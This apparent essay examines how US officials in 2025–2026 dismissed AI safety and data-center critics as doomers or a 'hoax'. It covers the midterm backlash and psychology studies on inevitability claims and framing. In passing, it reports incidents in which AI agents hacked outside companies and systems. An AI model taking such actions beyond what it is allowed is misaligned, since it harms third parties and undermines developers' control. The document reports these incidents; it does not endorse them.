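Vice President JD Vance made the charge at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The previous summit in Britain had been about AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". With that phrase, he dismissed a concern by describing the mood of the people who have it. He also argued that heavy regulation might kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies might be asking for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller ones. He acknowledged that some safety concerns were still valid. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

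In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic after Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, published an essay on why he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

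"Doomer" was a more plausible label than "Luddite" for AI executives who warned about the technology. It had earlier described people who expected oil shortages or climate change to end civilization, and it spread in arguments over AI in 2023. Calling an executive who sells AI a Luddite sounds absurd, as Atkinson had more or less admitted about Musk, but a company can sell a technology and still predict disaster from it.

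The suspicion of capture can be tested by checking whether a rule imposes a large fixed cost on every developer, since such a rule does favor the biggest. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* that the investment analyst Gil Luria made this argument without insults in September 2026, saying that only the large laboratories could afford the safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff. His argument supports exempting small developers, as SB 1047 did, more than having no rules.

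### "Backwards and poor"

By then most of the public's anger was about data centers. Voters blamed them for higher electricity bills, and candidates had started to win by agreeing. GZERO Media credits Abigail Spanberger's victory in the 2025 race for governor of Virginia partly to her promise to make data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity. Developers canceled 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from the research group Data Centre Watch cited in Novara Media's *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents* (2026).

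In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a moratorium on data centers so that legislators could study their effects on communities and energy prices. *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026) quotes Trump's response, in which he called the jobs and taxes "LIQUID GOLD" that would now go to other states. Although he attacked Hochul, he accepted much of the complaint she had acted on, writing in the same post that the companies "must pay for their own Water and Power", which was close to what Spanberger had promised.

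On August 31 Trump widened the attack to every town that objected. According to the text in Willis (2026), *Trump rages that angry towns defying his key priority will wind up*, he wrote that communities could refuse data centers only because they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". He warned against killing "the Golden Goose" and added that China was delighted and that plenty of other places wanted data centers. If so, one town's refusal does little harm to the industry, although many towns refusing at once could.

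Whether a data center makes a town richer depends on what the town gives up to get it. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports a projection by the research group Good Jobs First that the exemption will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. A community organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state finding billions for data centers while it closed their schools. These voters wanted to be richer too, but they disagreed with the president about whether data centers were worth what the state gave up for them.

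The insult also applied to members of Trump's own party. Bobic (2026), in *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution*, reports that many Republican candidates promised to pause new data centers, including Mike Rogers, who wanted a one-year pause in Michigan. Tim Burchett, a Republican congressman from Tennessee who wanted more local control, said, "I guess I'm backwards and poor." Republican strategists had already warned in a memo that if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost and data centers were blamed, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one".

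AI had opponents on both the left and the right. Bernie Sanders had backed a national moratorium on new data centers, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roytburg describes the two as uniting against AI. Their reasons overlap only partly. Nathan Sage, a Senate candidate in Iowa whom Sanders supported, said voters had told him they feared losing their jobs and disliked "youth talking to AI instead of people", according to an article that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted.

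### "Hoax"

In September the argument over data centers merged with the argument over loss of control. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development of the most powerful models after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump dismissed the critics as "negative" forces (The New Indian Express, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces*, 2026). The next day, September 14, he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that he said pleased only China (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

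Later that day, Trump told a conference of technology investors by phone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) notes that he put these fears in the same category as the Russia investigation and climate change. Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election.

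On the same Monday, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry criticized the calls to slow down and complained of "fear-mongering", the word the American government was using against the same people. The ministry may have been concealing what it hoped for, but its public statement gave no sign that China was pleased.

The backlash also included Republicans, contrary to Trump's claim that it was a Democratic invention. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, compared the claim with a poll in which 47 percent of likely Republican voters opposed building data centers for AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that the data center companies had dug their own grave.

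The administration had better arguments than these. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, which is true of fraud or hacking, though no federal law then required a developer to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Vance called the laboratories' request for rules a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture. Sacks argued that Altman and Amodei could slow down on their own, without a new framework. Either could, but whoever slowed down first would lose ground to the others, so they were asking for a rule that applied to everybody. Competitors who agreed to hold back products might also face antitrust suits.

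The attack on Amodei then became more personal. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser from outside it. The memo was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and has funded much AI safety research. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. He listed abortion and veganism among its faults without directly connecting them to Amodei. Anthropic's leaders have denied belonging to the movement. Even if they did belong, the memo's criticisms of it would not help determine whether an AI agent might escape its developers' control.

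Curi and Caputo also report something rarer, an official's explanation of why a critic didn't get a meeting. Months earlier, some of Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president. White House officials advised against it because, one senior official said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. This is one person's account, and relations had soured for other reasons, including a dispute in which the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. But it is much better evidence of exclusion than a speech full of insults, because the official described a decision and gave a reason unrelated to the merits of Amodei's views.

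The exclusion did not last. A few days after the memo came to light, Amodei had a private dinner with Trump at the White House (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's man of the moment*). The dinner went ahead although his critics had prepared a briefing to make him look bad (Curi, 2026, *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*).

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) makes clear in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'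 Safety Accord* that it is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no fine.

Two weeks after the president called the warnings a hoax, he asked companies to guard against the dangers described in them. The signers disagreed about what the accord committed them to. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Self-policing depends on executives listening to internal safety warnings, but on the same day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

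In October, as a follow-up, the government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and assigned an official to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The administration had begun to treat loss of control as a real issue, though it did not use that term.

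### The midterms

The elections of November 3 went badly for the people who made the charge. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters decided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, all except one in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a news report that voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, and those in Perry, Ohio, put financial conditions on companies that wanted tax breaks. Democrats who had taken hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). Husted lost in Ohio, as his party's strategists had feared. Rogers lost in Michigan, even though he had called for a pause and a pro-AI group had spent about $1 million on his behalf.

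Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state rules. Despite its spending, its candidates lost all three of its competitive races for Congress. The largest of these races was in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

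These results are limited evidence of how voters felt about AI, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and many of the losers would have lost anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The local measures are better evidence because people voted directly on data centers, with no party labels on the ballot. Groups that favored AI safety, with Anthropic among their main donors, also outspent the industry's groups, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Gage's figures.

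Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* had described many of Leading the Future's backers as despising Scott Wiener for SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, but he won a seat in Congress. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on advanced AI, lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending may have kept Bores from the nomination without removing support for AI safety from the race.

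### The labels that critics use

Critics of the industry won in 2026 partly by discrediting their opponents, as had been done to them. Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, called the result a rejection of "tech oligarchy" and "AI-powered kleptocracy", and Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, wrote of voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". The Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group funded partly by AI workers and teachers' unions, said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". A voter who accepts that aim can judge a candidate by who paid for his advertisements without asking what he would do about AI.

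The most common insult of this kind is "shill", a person who promotes something while hiding that he is paid to. Saikat Chakrabarti, a rival to Wiener's left, made a similar accusation when he suggested that Wiener would end up serving the technology companies, which was odd given their hostility to his bills. Like "doomer", the label doesn't show that someone is wrong, because a person can take money and be right. And if AI money disqualifies everyone who benefits from it, it disqualifies most of the candidates who ran on AI safety with help from Anthropic's donations.

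"Oligarch" is a little more useful than "shill" because it raises the real issue of how much a few companies and their owners should decide. But it doesn't help a town council work out what a data center will do to the water supply.

Democrats have also directed the charge at one another. In a report for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, former Biden official Dave Vorland blamed his party's hostility to the industry for its loss of working-class voters and young men. The report calls this hostility "faculty lounge populism", according to Saunders's summary in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. November's election results do not support Vorland's claim about voters, though results from a year without a Democratic wave might.

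### Which concerns got through

People worried about electricity bills, water and land have won the most, despite the president's insults. They have won a moratorium in New York and binding votes in dozens of towns. Much of their success comes from the fact that each data center already needs a permit, which a town can refuse without waiting for Congress to act or China to agree. Residents can also judge the effect on their electricity bills without understanding AI.

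Concerns about children have mostly escaped the charge, because few politicians want to accuse worried parents of opposing progress. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under ordinary consumer-protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Concerns about jobs got plenty of attention from candidates of both parties but led to little action. The local measures regulated buildings, and no one voted on severance pay or shorter hours.

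People who fear losing control of AI have gained a good deal since 2016, when they could be given an award that mocked them for warning about it. They now have California's disclosure law, a voluntary accord and a federal report in preparation, but none of these would stop a company from training a dangerous model. Hashim expects Congress to pass much stronger rules early in 2027, including mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign them. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026), who was Trump's first press secretary, wants his party to write the White House Accord into law. His advice suggests that some Republicans now see the word "hoax" as a liability.

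Ridicule does not appear to decide which concerns get a hearing. In the same month, Trump used the same words about data centers and about a robot takeover. The opponents of data centers went on to win almost everywhere, while the people worried about a takeover got promises. Local power over land explains more of the difference than what Trump wrote. Ridicule may still have hurt the second group somewhat, since they are warning about something that has not happened yet and so depend much more on being believed.

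The data center vote may also slow the work that worries them. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American data centers. But the two groups want different things. A town that objects to its electricity bill may be satisfied when a company agrees to build its own power plant, and the company can then train any model it wants.

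## What experiments and surveys show about such claims

The 2026 votes on data centers showed that many people opposed them, but not whether anything the president or the companies said had changed anyone's mind. Psychologists can test claims of inevitability more directly by telling some people that an outcome is certain and others that it is not, then comparing how the two groups feel about it. They have done this with elections, tuition fees and traffic laws, but apparently not with AI.

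### Liking what seems likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) describes a survey of 288 people at San Francisco's airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each survey began with a forecast attributed to experts said to have predicted the last four elections to within one percent. The forecast had five versions, ranging from Al Gore winning by 51 to 43 percent to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's victory would be for them, from 1 to 9.

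Republicans rated Gore higher and Bush lower when they had read that Gore was likely to win. Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell. They liked Bush slightly more as his chances rose, but that change may have been due to chance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern. Kay and colleagues interpret the shift as *rationalization*, meaning that people come to like an outcome more, or mind it less, because it seems settled.

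An election forecast also reveals what other voters think, so people may have been following the crowd. To rule this out, the researchers tested an outcome controlled by a university's trustees, telling 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a large or small change in tuition over the next three years. Students disliked a large increase less when it was more likely, and they were less keen on a large cut when it was less likely. The odds made no difference to their views of small changes, which would hardly affect them. At all three odds, students preferred cuts to increases. A separate group of students who read the same statements considered the 20 and 50 percent changes almost equally likely, so the experiment mainly compared a probable change with a doubtful one.

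The likelihood of an outcome does not always reduce opposition to it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, noted that psychologists also had good evidence for *reactance*, the tendency to resist a restriction and to value the threatened freedom more. They suspected that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and resist it otherwise.

In one experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some read nothing more. Others also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students told the law was certain supported lower limits more than those who had read only about safety, and students told it was probable supported them less. Students who rarely drove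 showed neither effect.

The researchers then told 258 American adults about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about the same ban in India, which would not affect them. When the ban was certain, the first group reported caring less about using a phone at the wheel than the second group did. When officials might still vote the ban down, the first group reported caring more. Whether the chance of defeat was small or moderate made little difference.

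Both studies were small. The phone study had about 32 people in each of its eight groups, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect by the usual standards. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. Laurin and colleagues also caution that some restrictions would be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalize, such as a decree that the state would arrange all marriages.

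These two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Forecasting an 80 percent chance of a tuition increase made it easier for students to bear, but forecasting that a ban would very probably pass made drivers resist it. One possible reason is that Kay and colleagues compared several forecasts with one another, whereas Laurin and colleagues compared a forecast with no forecast. Another is that students may not see low tuition as a freedom being taken away. It is therefore unclear whether calling AI "very likely" would lead to acceptance or resistance.

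### Before and after a rule takes effect

Outside the laboratory, people seem to mind a change less once it has happened. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied three real events. The smallest study was of San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 others in the following week, and the later group viewed the ban more favorably. Because the two groups were different people, recruited through Facebook, the comparison is suggestive at best.

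Ontario banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. Laurin surveyed 248 smokers and surveyed about half of them again two days after the ban took effect. This second group recalled having smoked less in those places than they had reported earlier, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* She thinks they adjusted their memories so that the law would feel less upsetting.

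In her last study, Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, in the week before his inauguration, and in the three days after it. People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him after the inauguration as to become more negative, even among those who said they had learned nothing new about him. Trump's presidency had been close to certain since November, so certainty alone cannot explain a change in January. Laurin attributes the change to "psychological realness", the sense that something is now part of one's life.

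*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) combines surveys of 49,674 people with six experiments on another 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). In the experiments, people in Britain and Germany gave their views on measures such as a vaccine mandate and a tax on meat. Half read that the measure was about to start, and half that it had been in place for a year. People resisted a measure more before it took effect than after, whatever they thought of the issue.

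Granulo and colleagues found that people focus on their personal losses before a rule takes effect and pay more attention to its benefits to society afterward. People resisted less when the researchers described those benefits in advance. The participants who read that a rule had been in place for a year had to imagine it, but the surveys of real laws gave similar results.

This research suggests that telling people AI is coming will not reconcile them to it, because resistance is strongest before a change arrives. It also suggests that voters who resent a proposed rule will probably mind it less after a year, which should encourage supporters of regulation. Both conclusions assume that people respond to AI as they do to a smoking ban, which nobody has shown.

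### What this predicts about AI

A claim that AI is inevitable should make people who believe it mind AI less and oppose it less, but it should provoke people who doubt it. In the experiments by Laurin and colleagues, people resisted a restriction when there was even a slim chance of stopping it. A resident whose town council can refuse a permit has better odds, which may be one reason voters rejected data centers so often in the 2026 midterms. Executives who say that AI is unstoppable and then warn that a new law could stop it also give listeners reason to doubt that it is inevitable.

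These effects should also depend on what people have at stake, since nonpartisans, infrequent drivers and students facing small tuition changes did not rationalize anything. An inevitability claim should therefore change feelings most among people who expect AI to affect them, such as workers who might lose their jobs.

Someone can also give up without rationalizing. A bookkeeper who believes AI will certainly take her job may stop going to union meetings and still hate the idea. Kay and colleagues and Laurin and colleagues measured what people said they liked, so their results do not show whether anyone became less willing to protest. Whether people have stopped objecting or only lost hope hardly matters to a legislator counting letters, but it matters a lot to critics of AI, because people who have only lost hope may return if the critics start to win.

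The comparison with traffic laws is also imperfect, because those laws take away a freedom and a specific government is responsible for them. AI is a collection of products and decisions by many companies, and most people remain free not to use it. The experiments more closely resemble an employer ordering its staff to use AI than a company releasing a new chatbot.

### What people expect and what they want

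Many Americans expect advanced AI and still want to restrain it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. Seventy-five percent thought companies would develop AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and 67 percent expected AI far beyond the best humans. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers proved the technology was safe, and 30 percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

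Bryson Gillette describes these expectations as "perceived inevitability", but they are only forecasts. Some respondents probably expected AI because they thought governments would do nothing, and half believed companies would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Respondents who knew more about what current AI can do were more likely to expect expert-level AI (86 percent of the best informed, against 59 percent of the least) and called for stronger rules. If believing that AI will arrive discouraged people from calling for rules, the best informed should have been the least likely to do so, but they also knew more about the risks, which could have outweighed any such effect.

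The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence, so it stood to benefit from public worry. Before the survey asked about superhuman AI, respondents were told that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They were also told that supporters promised "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". That summary is balanced, but it may have alarmed people who had never considered the subject.

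Polls by organizations with other interests have found similar results. In December 2025, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,001 registered voters for Fox News. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question comes close to testing the race argument because it gave voters that argument's main reason for speed. However, it did not tell them that caution might lose the United States its lead, so an opponent of regulation could fairly say that the careful option seemed to have no drawback. Voters disagreed much more about who should be in charge, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

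*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy. In the survey, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow, and 16 percent were not sure. People who think AI is moving too fast may not want any particular law, but it would be hard to argue that the 2 percent speak for ordinary people and that only a few alarmists disagree with them.

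GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* cautions that poll results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters phrase questions, whom they reach and when they ask. The agreement between Fox News, Pew and the Future of Life Institute gives some confidence in the general direction of opinion. Only the institute's survey measured support for a pause, so the exact level of that support is much less certain.

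Some people also seem to find talk of AI's bright future irritating. In May 2026, Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, told graduates in Florida that AI was "the next Industrial Revolution", and the crowd booed. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) uses the speech to contrast the industry's talk of inevitability with a growing backlash. The boos look like reactance, but graduates looking for their first jobs had other reasons to dislike the news.

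### Safety against innovation in seven countries

The charge of opposing progress would be most persuasive if the public valued innovation more than safety. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether it does, using a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers measure how much each feature matters to people without asking them directly.

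Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, roughly 56 percent against 44. That was about four times the effect of either other feature. People preferred safety whether the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing or war, and political ideology made no difference.

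The preference for safety was weaker in India and was not statistically significant in China. Respondents with high incomes, university education and professional jobs also favored safety less strongly. Legislators and company executives mostly belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much other people want safety.

Twelve points is a clear majority preference but far from unanimity. People gave even the less popular proposals ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so they were not rejecting innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals were hypothetical, and people gave up nothing by choosing one. Some who chose safety might change their minds if the safer rule delayed a medicine they needed.

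### Experiments on how people describe AI

Descriptions of AI change opinions, at least for a few minutes. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 American adults a short text on how AI could save energy, a short text on how much electricity it uses, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favorable text made people about 21 points more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, and the unfavorable one made them 29 points less optimistic.

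Views on policy changed much less. The unfavorable text raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points on the same kind of scale, and the favorable one lowered it by about 4, a drop that may have been due to chance. The favorable text raised support by about 15 points for subsidizing heating and cooling systems that use AI, but it had described energy savings in buildings. People responded nearly the same way whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

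An optimistic account of AI may also make people less willing to act. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either a statement by an invented politician or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A third said the future was uncertain and promised some of both kinds of policy.

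| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |
| Mixed | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilize. The optimistic and mixed statements had this effect, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to what critics of AI say, did not. The optimistic statement had a small effect. It resembles the reply that critics are holding back progress, since it promises that everyone will be better off if the technology goes ahead, but it did not insult anyone.

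Only about 3 percent of the participants signed a petition on the website Change.org, and the researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read. Two months later, they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found that the statements no longer had any effect on their views of policy. This does not show that the effect of repeated messages would also fade, because reading a single statement is very different from hearing years of speeches and advertisements. The researchers also thought their results explained why politicians avoided the subject of AI, but candidates of both parties campaigned on it in the midterms two years later.

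*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the charge of opposing progress. It used two of the frames that Nisbet and Scheufele had identified in science disputes, social progress and Pandora's box. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as Pandora's box. The difference could come from hope, fear or both. Calling critics enemies of progress is an insult, and it could easily have a different effect from praising a technology as progress.

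Experiments on how capable AI is, and when it will arrive, come closer to testing claims of inevitability. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a study in which people at first supported automating 30 percent of occupations, then 58 percent after reading that AI clearly outperformed human workers. The institute expects this kind of resistance to fade as AI improves. Yet according to the Fox News poll, the share of voters who were very or extremely worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years, to 63 percent, while AI improved greatly. People can accept that a machine would do a job better and still worry about the worker it replaces.

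ScienceBlog reports on an experiment that varied the date by which AI was supposed to take over jobs. People's support for government action hardly changed. Those who read a forecast for 2060 worried more about losing their jobs within the next ten years than those who read a forecast for 2026. The researchers suspect that people found the earlier date less believable. If so, an exaggerated forecast may reassure people. The study did not test how people respond to claims that nobody can prevent AI's arrival.

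A message that humans control AI can also lead people to set a concern aside. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and to say that it is not conscious. In focus groups and interviews, people who had feared that AI might take over became calmer after reading this and began to talk about AI as something humans could control. The institute considers this a success because it wants people to think about bias and regulation.

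But a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, so the message reassured people about loss of control without addressing the danger. Campaigners who want to dispel fatalism could instead point out that governments have stopped technologies before, which gives people a reason to act without suggesting that there is nothing to fear.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published experiment comparing people told that AI is inevitable with people told that it is not. None of the studies described here tested the word "Luddite" either. The effects of both the claim and the word would be fairly easy to test.

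To test the effect of inevitability claims, researchers could ask people about a bill that would require government approval before a company trains a more powerful AI system. Everyone would first read the same summary of the system's benefits and dangers, because people might otherwise respond to "inevitable" as if it meant "very capable". They would then read one of four versions of an official's statement. In one, the official doesn't mention whether such systems will be built. In the others, the official says that companies will build them whatever governments do, that companies probably will but Congress could still prevent it, or that whether they are built depends entirely on what governments decide.

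A week earlier, the researchers would have asked the same people how far they thought anyone could stop AI. They could then check whether the statement quiets people who already believe it and provokes people who doubt it. Afterward they would ask how welcome the new systems would be, and give everyone the chance to send a real message to their representative. Measuring both would separate the possible responses:

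| View of the new systems | Messages to representatives | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More favorable | Fewer | Rationalization |
| Unchanged | Fewer | Resignation |
| Less favorable | More | Reactance |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The claim has little effect |

The experiment would need about 4,300 people in each group, or roughly 17,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point fall from 45 percent at the usual standard of significance. Battiston and colleagues found changes of about that size, from the same starting level, in people's willingness to sign a petition. Researchers should also return to the participants after two months, and tell them at the end that the official was invented.

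To test the effect of the charge of opposing progress, researchers could show people an exchange in which an engineer warns that an AI system might escape its developers' control. Each group would see a company spokesman respond differently: he would give a counterargument, call her a Luddite, do both, or not reply. Comparing the four groups would show how much the insult adds to the argument. Researchers should also test "doomer", which is now the more common label.

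Participants could first say how likely they think the danger is, then choose whether to raise a similar concern under their own names in an online discussion with strangers. If some privately think the danger is real but decline to mention it, that would be direct evidence of silencing, which transcripts of hearings cannot provide.

Legislators, their staff and employees of AI companies are the people whose silence matters most, and they may not respond as the public does. Congressional staff know more about what Congress can do, so they may be harder to convince that nothing will work, but they also have reputations to protect. Researchers could recruit perhaps a few hundred of them, enough to detect a large effect of being called a Luddite but not an effect of 3 points.
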